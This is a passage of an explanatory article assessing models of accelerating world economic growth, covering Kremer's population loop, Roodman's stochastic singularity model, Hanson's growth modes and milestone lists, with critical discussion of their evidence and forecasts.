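| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | set to match |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0007 | 0 | no prediction |

If size had no effect and every ranking were equally likely, the chance of this order would be 1 in 24 for the four inhabited regions and 1 in 120 for all five. This is decent evidence against size having no effect.

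The comparison of five regions is much weaker evidence that size mattered because larger regions had more inventors. Davidson notes that Eurasia seems to have started with a better supply of plants and animals to domesticate than Australia, which may be enough to explain why Australians did not take up farming. A larger landmass is also likely to contain more climates and more rival societies. With only five regions, nobody can control for all these differences, and the odds of 1 in 120 don't account for them. The Tasmanians had also lost skills, such as making bone tools, which suggests that small groups have trouble keeping knowledge, a different process from inventing slowly.

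The ranking cannot measure B either, because any positive effect of population on technology would produce the same order. The predicted densities are a more informative test, with mixed results. The model correctly predicts almost no growth in Australia and Tasmania. But it predicts less than a sixth of the estimated density for the Americas, and Kremer had to assume a link between population and growth about six times as strong as in his regression to match the Old World's density. He suggests several reasons, including that the population estimate for 10,000 BCE may be too low and that sub-Saharan Africa was counted as part of the Old World. Changing both raises the prediction for the Americas to about 0.2, which is closer to the estimate but shows how much the result depends on the starting figures.

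### How much premodern growth came from new ideas

Population and growth could have risen together mainly for reasons other than invention. Garfinkel argues that the model probably overstates the role of innovation before industrialization. He attributes much of China's growth between 200 and 1800 CE to new crops, first early-ripening rice from Champa, in what is now Vietnam, and later plants from the Americas. People also turned marshes into rice paddies, terraced hillsides, and traded in larger markets. New machines and better farming methods seem to have mattered less.

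Roodman answers that economists use "technology" for anything that lets a society produce more from the same inputs, including its institutions and culture. A larger population may contain more societies that try different arrangements, and others can copy the ones that work. This answers part of the objection. A farmer who plants a foreign crop is using someone else's discovery, as one would expect if ideas are nonrival. But American crops reached China because ships crossed the oceans, and the date they arrived seems unlikely to have depended simply on population size. Draining a marsh also adds farmland, which the model treats as fixed.

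Population growth can account for a minor share of the increase in new ideas even in a model built around the same loop. In a simulation by Jones, people produce 110,000 times as many new ideas a year in the 20th century as in 25,000 BCE. The larger population accounts for a factor of 108, and researchers' use of earlier discoveries for a factor of 4. The remaining factor of 245 comes from an increase in the share of output that goes to inventors, which Jones links to better property rights. He introduced changes in that share to make the model match the population record exactly, so the factor of 245 partly reflects what the loop failed to explain by itself.

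### How the demographic transition breaks the loop

The loop works only while extra output turns into extra people. Kremer's simple model assumes this happens instantly, but there is a limit to how fast people can have children. As technological progress accelerates, population eventually grows more slowly than output, and income per person starts to rise.

Rising incomes speed up population growth when incomes are low but slow it when they are high. As wages rise, parents give up more income for the time they spend on children, and families put more into each child's education. Birth rates then fall, following an earlier fall in death rates, in what demographers call the demographic transition. In Kremer's fuller model, accelerating growth therefore ends because it raises incomes enough to slow population growth.

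Davidson dates the break in the richest countries to about 1880. Since then, more output has made people there richer and better educated but has not led to more people. Machines still accumulate as output grows, but he argues that without extra people, the returns to machines and ideas are too weak to keep growth accelerating. On Kremer's regression line, the roughly 8.3 billion people alive in November 2026 would be increasing by 4.3% a year, but the actual rate is a little under 1%.

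### Was the singularity cancelled in 1960?

The blogger Scott Alexander has used this break to argue that the singularity was on its way until about 1960 and was then cancelled. He credits most of the good ideas in the argument to a conversation with the AI researcher Paul Christiano.

Alexander plotted how long the world economy took to double at different dates. The doubling times fell along a nearly straight line that would have reached zero in the early 21st century, but they stopped falling around 1960. He attributes both the fall and its end to population. For most of history, more wealth meant more food, more people, and so more inventors. Machines such as tractors could replace workers, but not inventors. On this account, total output stayed on trend through the Industrial Revolution, but it began to grow faster than the population, so the gains went into higher incomes instead of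 larger populations.

Like the 1960 plot, the straight line has the weakness that it depends partly on the chosen end date, in this case 2020, but the slowdown does not depend on the graph.

The slowdown refutes any model in which output always produces more people, but the loop predicts acceleration only while that link holds. Davidson takes the slowdown as confirmation that the link was driving the acceleration. The order of events fits his view. In the leading economies, birth rates began to fall around 1880, and growth in income per person stopped accelerating by about 1900. For the world as a whole, population growth peaked around 1970, and output growth has fallen short of the hyperbolic trend since about 1960.

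Falling birth rates are not enough to explain the slowdown, however. In the simple model, the growth rate of technology depends on the size of the population, not on how fast it is growing. World population has nearly tripled since 1960, so the growth rate of technology should have nearly tripled too. Kremer finds that when φ = 1, technology keeps accelerating after birth rates fall, as long as population is still growing. Technology in the leading economies has not accelerated like that.

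Explaining steady growth also requires that ideas be getting harder to find, with φ below 1. Technology's growth rate then settles at a level proportional to the population's growth rate, so slower population growth slows technological progress. Alexander mentions that the easiest discoveries may be gone but treats this as a complication, even though his conclusion depends on it.

American history does not fit this amended version well. Roodman notes that US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while income per person kept growing at about the same rate. The best reply is that the number of researchers matters more than the number of people, and a growing share of the population went into research. Americans could also use ideas from abroad. This explanation is plausible, but it drops the simple link between population and growth that Kremer tested.

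So the break is compatible with the loop but is only weak evidence for it. Kremer added falling birth rates to his model more than two decades after population growth had peaked, so the model did not predict the slowdown in advance. A single transition from slow to fast growth, with no loop, would also have ended in a levelling off. The coming decades offer a better test. Davidson expects that as population growth slows, the number of researchers and income per person will both grow more slowly, unless AI systems take over much of the research.

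## World output as one continuous acceleration

World population growth began to slow around 1970, but growth in total output slowed much less because income per person kept rising. So the economy as a whole might still be on a hyperbolic path, even though population has left its own. In 2020, Roodman released the most thorough model for testing this possibility. He added random shocks to the growth equation of von Foerster's group and estimated it from twelve thousand years of gross world product.

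He intended the model as a check on ordinary forecasts. Population growth is slowing and income per person in the richest countries has grown steadily for two centuries, so a forecaster who reasons from present conditions would expect world growth to settle at 2.5% a year or less. He calls this an inside view. For his outside view, he ignores these details and considers only how fast the economy has tended to grow at each size. He does not think the outside view should simply replace the inside one.

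### Why output, and why from 10,000 BCE

Roodman prefers output to population because he considers it a better indicator of a society's capacity to innovate. Output also suits the equation better, because societies put part of it into tools, schooling, research and children, all of which raise later output, whereas population growth depends on more than the number of people. When he fits the same model to population, B is almost unchanged at 0.56, but the median date of the singularity moves from 2047 to 2175, presumably because of the fall in birth rates.

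Estimates of output go back a million years, but the oldest are especially speculative. He also thinks that language, which he dates to 40,000–50,000 years ago, changed how technology spreads. Before then, a better handaxe may have spread no faster than its maker's descendants. Starting in 10,000 BCE excludes the period before language.

His preferred series has 35 growth intervals. He gives the oldest figures, which rest mostly on population estimates, about a third of the weight of modern ones. After 1950 he keeps one figure per decade, plus 2019, because annual figures contain booms and slumps that soon reverse, which could make high output appear to lead to slow growth.

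### Putting chance inside the process

The 1960 population formula is a fixed curve, and each population estimate differs from it by a random amount. These errors don't affect later predictions. If a plague leaves population below the curve in 1350, the formula still predicts the same population for 1500.

If the growth rate depends on the size of the economy, a real shock that reduces output also slows later growth. With B = 0.55, losing a quarter of output lowers the growth rate by about 15% and lengthens the remaining time to the singularity by about 17%. A loss of that size 700 years before the projected singularity would delay it by about 120 years.

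Roodman builds such effects in by letting chance act on growth at every moment. Informally, his equation is

growth rate = s·Y^B + δ + random shock

where Y is gross world product and δ is a constant, negative if skills are lost and buildings decay. The exact version is

dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y) dt + σ·√(Y · Y^(1+B)) dW

The first term is the expected change over a short time dt. In the second term, dW is a random step with mean zero and variance dt, and σ scales that step. Economists use similar equations to price stock options.

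He chose the form of the random term for convenience. Written in terms of Y^−B, the equation becomes a well-studied process with exact formulas for its probabilities. But this form makes B control both the acceleration and the size of the shocks, so he warns that the model's estimate of how random history was may be wrong.

Kremer's regression used a single error term for each period, whatever its length. Two five-year predictions of that kind do not combine into the corresponding ten-year prediction, which matters for a series with gaps of nine to 5,000 years. Roodman's equation gives consistent predictions over any interval, and on simulated histories with a known exponent B, it recovered B much more precisely than Kremer's method did.

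Running the fitted equation repeatedly from the same starting point produces alternative histories. In one of the 20 that Roodman plots, output reaches infinity, or "explodes", by 3000 BCE, and in others it has not done so by 5000 CE. He imagines that in the early case somebody invented the wheel a thousand years sooner, which led to other discoveries.

### The estimates

The preferred estimate of B is 0.55 (standard error 0.05), so the growth rate doubles each time output rises about 3.5-fold. A statistical test firmly rejects exponential growth.

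Actual output mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of 10,000 simulations that start in 10,000 BCE. The fit is good but less impressive than it sounds, because Roodman chose the parameters to match this same series and the simulated paths spread very widely.

In simulations that start in 10,000 BCE, the median year in which output explodes to infinity is 1527, so the real economy is several centuries late but well within the range of outcomes. In projections from actual output in 2019, the median year is 2047, give or take 16 years, and the chance that output never explodes is about 1 in 10^69. Roodman had hoped that adding randomness to the model would make infinite output possible rather than inevitable, but it remained almost certain.

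Those 16 years are the 95% margin of error on the median date. Neither that margin nor the tiny chance of no explosion accounts for the possibility that the equation itself is wrong.

The results also depend on which data he includes:

| Data | B | Median explosion, from 2019 | Chance of never exploding, from the first date |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 10,000 BCE, by decade after 1950 | 0.55 | 2047 | close to zero |
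| From 10,000 BCE, annual after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 | 15% |
| From 1 million BCE, by decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 | 61% |
| From 1 million BCE, annual after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 | 98% |

B is well above zero in every row, and every version puts the explosion in this century. But the estimated chance that the takeoff would ever happen depends entirely on the sample. In the last row, it was only 2% for our ancestors of a million years ago. Roodman offers two explanations. Humanity may have been lucky, since only a species that had taken off would be able to study its economic history. Or the model may be missing something important, which he considers certain in any case.

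He also checked whether errors in the ancient figures could explain the result. When he multiplied or divided the earliest figures by 2.7 and made smaller changes to later ones, B stayed between 0.49 and 0.62 and the date stayed between 2043 and 2050. This suggests that errors all in one direction would have little effect, but it provides little evidence about the effect of errors in the pattern of growth between one ancient date and the next.

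### Runs of surprises

A curve can fit a whole series well and still be wrong about particular periods. To check for this, Roodman refitted the equation using only the data before a given date, then simulated forward to that date. Actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations based on data up to 1700. One such result means little, because one observation in twenty should be that high by chance. But output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though each simulation started from the actual level at the previous date. The four observations since 1990 were all low relative to the simulations.

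If the equation were right, each period's shocks would be independent of the previous period's, and high and low results would be mixed at random. The chance that three particular observations in a row all land above the 90th percentile is 1 in 1,000, and the chance of such a run somewhere among the 14 dates Roodman tested is about 1 in 100. A run of high or low results suggests that growth had changed for some lasting reason other than the size of the economy.

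A formal test on the full series gives the same result. If the shocks were independent, there would be only a 0.7% chance of finding neighbouring results as similar as these. Growth may still depend partly on size, but size and independent shocks are not enough to explain the record. The Industrial Revolution looks much more like a break in this test than it did on the graph that turns the hyperbola into a straight line, where it looked like a ripple. Roodman himself concludes that 19th-century growth "broke with the past".

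Recent growth has been well below the rate implied by Roodman's model. Ignoring random shocks, the time left until the singularity is 1 / (B × growth rate). If B is 0.55 and the singularity was 28 years away in 2019, the growth rate that year should have been 1 / (0.55 × 28), or about 6.5%. By Roodman's figures, the world economy grew by 2.9% in 2019 and by an average of 3.6% a year from 2010.

The table extends the calculation to earlier periods by scaling the 6.5% down according to the size of the economy at the time. The table is only illustrative, because the real model includes shocks and he refitted it for each test.

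| Period | Growth implied by size at the start (% a year) | Actual growth (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1000 CE | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| 1000–1500 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| 1500–1700 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| 1700–1820 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| 1820–1870 | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| 1870–1913 | 0.65 | 2.1 |
| 1913–1950 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| 1950–1970 | 1.5 | 4.9 |
| 1970–1990 | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| 1990–2010 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| 2010–2019 | 5.5 | 3.6 |

The curve passes through the middle of the data, but growth was below it for 1,700 years, above it for nearly 300, and below it again after 1990.

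Recent growth has also been too steady for the model. With the estimated σ, a typical random shock in 2019 would move that year's growth by about 10 percentage points, but actual world growth stayed between −0.7% and 5.8% in every year from 2000 to 2019. Because the model allows such large shocks, a single decade of 3.6% growth is not very improbable under it, and the evidence against the model comes mainly from the runs.

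### Models with several factors of production

A single equation for output leaves out what the economy consists of. Economists usually describe output as the product of several inputs, such as labour, machinery, skills and technology. In the standard model, which Robert Solow developed in the 1950s, output pays for new machines, but technology and the labour force grow at fixed rates that the model does not explain. Long-run growth is steady because Solow assumed steady growth in those two inputs.

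In Roodman's model, output adds to every factor of production, including technology. His example economy starts with one unit each of labour, machinery, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output a year. Over each generation, every factor grows by the economy's annual output at the start of that generation. Doubling labour, machinery and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again. The last row extends his example by one generation.

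| Generation | Units of each factor | Output per year | Increase in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | |
| First | 2 | 4 | 4-fold |
| Second | 6 | 36 | 9-fold |
| Third | 42 | 1,764 | 49-fold |

If technology stayed at one unit, output would double every generation and growth would be exponential. When technology grows too, output is the square of the number of units, and in continuous time the growth rate is proportional to the square root of output. This is the growth equation with B = 0.5, close to the 0.55 he estimates from history. He infers that investing a given amount of output in technology has produced roughly the same improvement over the long run, even if ideas have become harder to find in recent decades.

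As in Kremer's model, growth can still become explosive when new ideas get harder to find. Roodman measures returns to research on a scale where zero means constant returns and negative values mean diminishing returns. Recent American data give a value of about −3, and growth in his example economy would remain explosive down to −9. This result assumes, however, that the population grows when output rises, as the stock of machines does.

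These economies are also very sensitive to their starting values. In one simulation, population begins at 1 and the other three factors at 0.03117. Population falls, the economy barely changes for a long time, and then output explodes around 1800. If the other factors start at 0.03107 instead, a difference of 0.3%, the economy shrinks forever. He picked the higher value to produce a takeoff at about the right date, so the resemblance to history is not evidence for the model. The simulations do show that long stagnation followed by sudden growth can happen without any change in the model's rules.

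### From explosion to collapse

Roodman also adds natural resources, which sunlight slowly renews and production uses up, and this can reverse the outcome. At first the economy is too small to use much of them, so resources accumulate and bring the takeoff forward by about a thousand years. Output then soars and depletes resources faster than they recover, and output falls to almost nothing.

He hopes this is unrealistic. He fixed the rate at which production does damage, so the people in the simulation never respond to scarcity by, for instance, switching to cleaner energy or cleaning up their water. But the exercise shows that the feedback that produces infinite output in a simple model can also produce a peak and a crash once a limit is added. This answers the common objection that a theory of accelerating growth must be wrong because it predicts infinite output.

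Output also becomes infinite in the model partly because the mathematics treats innovation as a stream of infinitely small steps that reach the whole world at once. Real inventions take time to spread, and any delay keeps output finite. Output could still become enormous, and Roodman considers artificial intelligence the most plausible cause.

He therefore interprets the infinity as a sign of instability. When every factor feeds the others, steady growth is an unlikely special case, and the typical outcomes are explosion and decline. This seems a fair account of the equations, but it is weaker as a claim about the world. It assumes that output still feeds every factor, and income per person in the leading economies has grown steadily for about two centuries.

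### Davidson's case against the forecast

Davidson looks at explosive growth, meaning growth above 30% a year, rather than objecting to the model's prediction of infinite output. The model's median date for the first year of such growth is 2043, with an 80% range from 2034 to 2065.

He distrusts that date mainly because the demographic transition broke the link from output to population. The equation for output does not include population, but he treats it as a condensed version of the models in which every factor, including population, grows with output. On this argument, the forecast applies to an economy that no longer exists, and slow growth since 1960 is to be expected.

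He is also unsure how well the model explains the period before 1900. The ancient data are poor, and he counts the unexpectedly fast growth around the Industrial Revolution as evidence for a one-time step up in the growth rate. He still thinks feedback from size to growth probably played an important part.

The forecast has another weakness, whatever caused the slowdown. The equation predicts growth from the size of the economy, without separately accounting for how fast it has been growing. When growth is slower than expected, the predicted acceleration mostly just moves later. With data through 2000, Roodman's model gave 2031 as the median date for the explosion. Adding data through 2019 moved that date to 2047.

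The gap has widened since. For a singularity in 2047, the version without chance requires growth of 8.7% in 2026, but the International Monetary Fund's October forecast for the year was 3.1%. If B stays at 0.55 and growth starts from 3.1%, the singularity is 59 years away, in about 2085. That date is no more reliable than 2047, because it still assumes that growth will again rise with output. Davidson would trust such an extrapolation only if extra output could once more produce extra workers, which he thinks advanced AI might make possible.

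## Several singularities, and whether the count begins with humans

The long runs of growth below and above Roodman's curve would be expected if growth held at a steady rate, jumped, and then settled at a new one. Robin Hanson had built a model of this kind two decades earlier. Roodman credits him as the first to study output, rather than population, over such a long period.

In Hanson's account, history contains several singularities only if the word means a jump in growth, not a point where growth becomes infinite. On this view, the past jumps are the main evidence about how large another one might be. Hanson counts two in human history, the switch to farming and the switch to industry. He and several other writers have looked for more by starting the series before humans existed.

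### Three steady eras

Hanson took DeLong's estimates of world output and replaced those for before 10,000 BCE with two newer population estimates. The replaced figures came from a single source about forty years old. One of the new estimates is about 10,000 people two million years ago. The other is half a million people sometime between 1 million and 500,000 BCE, which Hanson dated to 750,000 BCE. The resulting series has 54 points.

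His simplest model adds several exponential curves, each with its own constant growth rate. The largest curve at any date mostly determines how fast the whole economy grows. A small, fast-growing activity hardly affects total growth at first, but it must eventually overtake a large, slow one, and total growth speeds up.

A sum of four curves fitted the data well, and visibly better than a sum of three. The extra curve, with a doubling time of 58 years, had no obvious meaning. It seemed to be needed only because the Industrial Revolution was more gradual than a simple sum allows. Hanson therefore tried another way of combining the curves, which needed only three. The table gives both sets of results from the May 2000 version.

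| Mode | Doubling time, four curves added | Becomes largest | Doubling time, three curves combined | Becomes largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | start of series | 224,000 years | start of series |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE | 909 years | 4856 BCE |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | | |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The table dates farming from when it overtook hunting, not from when it began. A reader of Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, objected that the date was too late because people began to farm thousands of years earlier, and suggested that writing better explained a spurt around 5000 BCE. But the farming curve allows for that earlier start. Extended back to 10,000 BCE, it is a little over 1% of the hunting curve, which is plausible for a few early villages.

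At 30,000 BCE, the same curve gives less than a hundredth of one person. As Roodman describes it, the underlying assumption is that the growth processes were already present in our ape-like ancestors and took different lengths of time to become visible. The model can describe how farming spread once it existed, but it can't explain why farming began when it did.

### How one mode takes over from another

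To combine two modes of size x and y, Hanson used a formula that economists call constant elasticity of substitution, or CES:

C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

The power a controls how suddenly the faster mode takes over. When a = 1, the formula is an ordinary sum. When a is very large, C is the larger of x and y, so the economy switches instantly from one growth rate to the other. As a falls towards zero, the transition slows without limit.

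One can see why by working out the growth rate of C. It is a weighted average of the two modes' growth rates, and the weight on the new mode is

w = y^a / (x^a + y^a)

For w to rise from 10% to 90%, y^a has to grow 81-fold relative to x^a. With a = 1, a simple sum, this takes about 6.3 doublings of the new mode relative to the old one. Hanson estimates a = 2.4 for farming, which reduces the number to 2.6 doublings, or about 2,400 years. For industry he estimates a = 0.094, which raises it to 67 doublings. At 6.3 years each, these take about 430 years, compared with 40 years for a simple sum.

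Hanson explains these numbers in economic terms. Farming replaced hunting quickly because the two competed for the same land and labour. Farming stayed important for longer after industry arrived because each helped the other, as better farming freed workers for factories and factories made better farm tools.

The fitted numbers for industry make this hard to accept literally. In 1750, the industrial curve is less than a trillionth the size of the older economy, yet it already supplies about 90% of world growth. No real sector behaved like that. Hanson himself also found it odd that much of today's non-farming economy would have to count as "old", because industry does not become the larger part until 2020.

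He suggested that the new mode might be science rather than factories. The number of scientific journals had doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took around a century to double. The number of American engineers doubled every 10 years and the number of important discoveries every 20. These rates are close to the industrial mode's, but he thought the match supported the idea only weakly. With many measures to choose from, it is easy to find one that grows at a given rate.

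The slow transition also predicts that in 2020 the economy would be halfway between the farming growth rate and an industrial rate of about 11% a year. World growth should therefore have risen from about 4.2% in 1970 to 5.7% in 2026, and still be rising. It has instead averaged about 3.5% since 1970 and is now slightly lower. Hanson preferred this version, but it missed the recent slowdown, although by less than Roodman's curve did. The sum of four curves is closer, with a predicted steady rate of about 4.6%.

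### What a 2% error is worth

In the May 2000 version, the average error was 1.8% for the four added curves, 1.7% for the three combined ones, and 10% for the best hyperbola. Hanson again reports in the abstract of the final version (December 2000) that both of his models fit the series well.

Much of this large difference comes from the greater flexibility of the exponential models. Each exponential curve needs a starting size and a growth rate, so four curves have eight adjustable numbers. The CES version also has eight, six for its three curves and two for the powers. A hyperbola has at most three. It also cannot follow a slowdown in growth, and the one Hanson fitted reached infinity in 2004, a few years after his data ended.

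In a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman raised a more basic problem with such comparisons. If a researcher attributes every gap between a curve and the data to error, "every model then fits", even one shaped like the Manhattan skyline. Choosing between models also requires an account of how the errors arise, which Hanson's model lacks. Hanson attributed his largest errors to fluctuations lasting 500 to 1,500 years, long enough to look like separate eras. A reader of his blog was puzzled that the flattest stretch of DeLong's chart runs from classical Greece to the end of the Roman Empire.

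Forecasting data that was not used to fit the model is a better test. Using only the figures up to 1900, the sum of four curves predicted that output would grow 35-fold during the 20th century, and it grew 37-fold. The CES version predicted 22-fold growth, because it put the midpoint of the industrial transition in 2060 instead of 2020. Its estimate of the industrial doubling time barely changed. Hanson concluded that the model estimates growth rates more reliably than dates. The result for the four curves is impressive, though he chose that number of curves knowing the 20th-century data. The acceleration was also well under way by 1900, so the test shows only that the model can forecast the rest of a jump that has already begun.

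The evidence for a steady hunting era is even thinner, consisting of the two early population estimates and a figure of about 4 million people when farming began. Whether growth looks steady depends on the date of the middle of these three figures, which could fall anywhere within a range of half a million years. If the date is 750,000 BCE, growth looks steady, with population doubling about every 220,000 years before then and every 250,000 years after. But growth slowed by nearly half if the date is 1 million BCE, and sped up by more than 60% if it is 500,000 BCE. Hanson cites genetic evidence that "cannot reject exponential growth" over this period, which is much weaker than evidence for exponential growth.

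### The case for another jump

Hanson used the model to make an argument about the future in his 2008 article for IEEE Spectrum. The argument starts from the claim that growth within an era should be steady. Most innovations improve one small part of a large system, and the world economy has more parts than any other system people have made, so the effects of individual inventions average out. Easy ideas run out, which slows growth, but a larger economy can explore more ideas, which speeds it up. World output between 1950 and 2003 fits this account, since no particular technology visibly changed the growth rate despite enormous technical change.

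Steady growth has nevertheless given way to much faster growth twice. The farming economy grew about 250 times as fast as the hunting economy, and the industrial economy about 60 times as fast as the farming economy. Fire, writing, and the computer had no effect on this scale, so Hanson infers that a very few innovations differ from all the rest.

He adds that each switch took much less time than the economy had previously needed to double. Farming took over within a few millennia, when the doubling time had been about 230,000 years. Industry took over in a few centuries, when the doubling time had been 900 years. He calls these switches singularities because someone used to the old pace would have found them abrupt. The claim is much stronger for farming, since on the CES estimates the industrial transition lasts nearly half of a farming-era doubling time.

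The next premise is that a new switch would resemble the old ones. If it did, growth would speed up by another factor of 60 to 250, and Hanson concludes that the economy would double every week to every month. But dividing the industrial doubling time of 15 years by those factors gives three weeks to three months. A range of a week to a month would follow from the CES model's doubling time of 6.3 years, but the world economy has never grown that fast.

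By Hanson's count, the economy doubled nine times in the hunting era, seven times in the farming era and ten times so far in the industrial era, so another switch already looked overdue in 2008. He thought the most likely cause was machines that could do most human work, because wages make up about two thirds of income in rich countries and no improvement to a single industry could have so large an effect.

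### Two jumps are very few

An argument from similar cases depends on how many cases there are and how alike they are. Human history has two jumps in the growth rate, of about 60-fold and 250-fold. If the logarithms of such jumps follow a bell curve, the usual 95% range for a third jump, given only those two, runs from growth tens of thousands of times slower to growth about a billion times faster. Both ends are implausible, but a range this wide means that the estimate of 60- to 250-fold for the next jump rests almost entirely on the assumption that it would fall between the previous two, or close to them.

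Information about the timing is just as scarce, as a commenter on the LessWrong post *Phase transitions and AGI* pointed out. In May 2000 Hanson calculated when the next mode should arrive if the industrial mode doubled output as many times as hunting or farming had. The CES version gave 1996 and 1976, both already past. When he instead counted how many times each mode's own curve doubled while it was the largest, he got 2067 and 2075. The choice of counting method moves the date by about 80 years, and the historical record gives no reason to prefer either.

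Even the size of past jumps depends on the form of the model. The CES version has two jumps, of about 240-fold and 150-fold. In the sum of four curves, the Industrial Revolution is two smaller jumps of about 15-fold and 4-fold, which suggest that the next jump would also be much smaller. Hanson's forecasts changed accordingly as he developed the model. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, announced the early results, and the abstract of the final paper is the source for December 2000.

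| Version | Doubling time in the next mode |
|---|---|
| June 1998 | one month to four years |
| May 2000, four curves added | about 18 days to four years |
| May 2000, CES | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks |
| December 2000 | "days, not years" |
| 2008 | a week to a month |

A good theory of what caused the jumps could make up for the lack of cases, because economists could then check whether the same conditions were present again. Hanson suggests that a new mode might be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. Alternatively, a larger economy might make more attempts at finding one. Both ideas are reasonable, but neither explains why farming multiplied growth by 250 rather than by 3, and the first could fit a jump at almost any date.

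These explanations also bring the growth-mode view closer to its rival, because they imply that a larger economy tends to grow faster in the long run. The remaining dispute is whether size has this effect continuously or only at rare thresholds.

### A staircase can also lead to infinity

Roodman states that if the revolutions continued, each bringing a faster mode of growth than the last, they would produce a singularity even though growth within every mode was exponential.

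According to the abstract of Hanson's final paper, each mode multiplied output by a few hundred, or roughly eight doublings, and grew about a hundred times faster than its predecessor. If an economy that doubles every 15 years entered a new mode a hundred times faster, it would double every 55 days and complete eight doublings in about 14 months. The next mode would complete its eight doublings in four to five days, and the one after that in about an hour. If this pattern continued, infinitely many modes would fit into less than 15 months.

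Over a long enough period, such a staircase looks like a hyperbola. Output doubled nine times in the hunting era before the growth rate doubled eight times, and seven times in the farming era before the growth rate doubled about six times. In the hyperbolic equation, these ratios of growth-rate doublings to output doublings correspond to an exponent B between 0.8 and 0.9, which is higher than Roodman's 0.55 and not far below the value of about 1 in the 1960 population formula.

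Both views imply that growth tends to rise with size over the long run, so evidence of that tendency can't distinguish between them. They differ about the long stretches between the revolutions, when the growth rate keeps rising if growth is hyperbolic but stays flat if it follows a staircase. The steady growth of recent decades fits the staircase better, but it fits a single transition with no further steps equally well.

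Hanson considers it unreasonable to forecast an infinite series of new growth modes, and more reasonable to ask whether, after several modes, there might be one more. Even a slow new mode, in which the economy doubled every two years, would complete twenty doublings in forty years, and he thinks the economy would soon reach physical limits after that.

### Adding brains and the universe

The series has three jumps instead of two if it includes an earlier era proposed by Hanson, in which animal brains grew. The largest animals' mass doubled about every 70 million years after the Cambrian explosion, when animals first became common in the fossil record some 550 million years ago. Brain size relative to body size doubled about every 50 million years. Together these figures imply that the largest brains doubled every 34 million years, or about sixteen times. The number of human hunters then doubled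 about 150 times as fast.

Including the brain era makes the forecast look far more precise. With a third jump of 150-fold, the 95% range for the next one narrows to between about 4-fold and 5,000-fold, or a doubling time between four years and one day. The brain era also puts the next transition at a date still in the future, around 2075, if the industrial era lasts for sixteen doublings as the brain era did. Much of the argument's apparent strength therefore depends on an era that had no economy.

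Hanson acknowledges that the growth of brains is not obviously a growth in output. He includes it because an economy had to wait for a land animal with hands and a large brain. That is a good reason to think brains mattered, but it does not explain why the doubling times of brain size and human population should belong to one series. If he had chosen body mass instead, the jump would have been about 300-fold. He also suggests, more speculatively still, an era before brains in which the universe itself grew.

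Another reader of his blog drew almost the opposite conclusion from the same starting point. This reader suggested that perhaps only the evolution of humans counts as a singularity, because it changed how improvement happens, from the exchange of DNA to the exchange of thoughts in words. Farming and industry would then be events within one era. The reader gave no growth rates, but the suggestion shows how much the number of singularities depends on what kind of change one counts.

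### Lists of milestones

Other writers list important events and look at the gaps between them, which avoids the problem of finding one quantity to measure. Roodman traces the idea to François Meyer, who in 1947 identified four upswings in human development, in 4500 BCE, 550 BCE, 1100 CE and 1750 CE. The gaps are about 3,950, 1,650 and 650 years, so each is roughly 40% as long as the one before. If the pattern continued, the gaps would shrink to nothing around 2180.

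Later lists go back much further. Theodore Modis compiled 27 milestones, from the birth of the Milky Way to the internet and the sequencing of the human genome. Ray Kurzweil, a technologist at Google, used them in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. The Russian physicist Alexander Panov made his own list, which runs from the origin of life to the information revolution of about 1950. Panov (2005), in *Scaling law of the biological evolution*, expresses the pattern as

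t_n = t* − T/aⁿ

Here t_n is the date of the nth milestone, T is the length of the whole period, and t* is the date toward which the milestones converge. He estimated a at 2.67, so each phase lasts a little over a third as long as the previous one, and put t* at 2004, give or take 15 years.

Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, turned each gap into a rate by dividing one by its length. A gap of 100 years, for example, is a rate of 0.01 milestones a year. He then fitted a hyperbola to each list:

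Modis and Kurzweil: rate = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

Panov: rate = 1.886 / (2027 − t)

A numerator near 2 means that the wait for the next milestone is always about half the time left until the end date. Both curves account for 99.9% of the variation, and their end dates are close to 2026.87, the date from the population formula. Kurzweil had called the acceleration exponential and put the singularity in 2045. Korotayev points out that an exponential curve has no singularity, and that Kurzweil's own graph shows a hyperbola.

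### Who chooses the milestones

The obvious objection is that the people who choose the events live at the end of the list and know recent events in much more detail than old ones. Suppose a historian in 2000 picks events 4,000, 2,000, 1,000, 500 and 250 years old, using a coarser scale for the more distant past. The gaps between events halve and converge on the year 2000. A historian who used the same method in the year 1000 would have found a singularity in the year 1000.

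Modis's list shows clear signs of such a habit. One milestone, dated to 430 million years ago, combines the Cambrian explosion with the arrival of plants on land and the first trees, insects, amphibians and reptiles. Those events cover more than a hundred million years. Among the recent entries, the steam engine, the radio, the transistor and the internet belong to four separate milestones within about 220 years. Splitting the old entries as finely as the recent ones would make the acceleration weaker.

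Korotayev had similar doubts at first. He writes that he has many complaints about how Modis and Panov described, selected and dated their milestones. He changed his mind because the two men had worked independently and shared no sources. Their lists differ a great deal, especially between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, yet almost the same curve fits both.

That reasonably answers the objection that one person arranged the events to suit a theory, but it does little to address the objection that the two men shared a point of view, since both compiled their lists around 2000 and would have known the recent past best. The 99.9% fit adds little evidence, because the rates range from less than one milestone per billion years to several per century, and almost any list with steadily shrinking gaps will lie close to a smooth curve over such a range.

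The acceleration is probably not entirely an illusion of memory. All life on Earth was single-celled for a very long time, and the earliest stone tools changed little over hundreds of thousands of years. But the lists cannot show whether the speed-up follows a hyperbola, let alone when that hyperbola would end.

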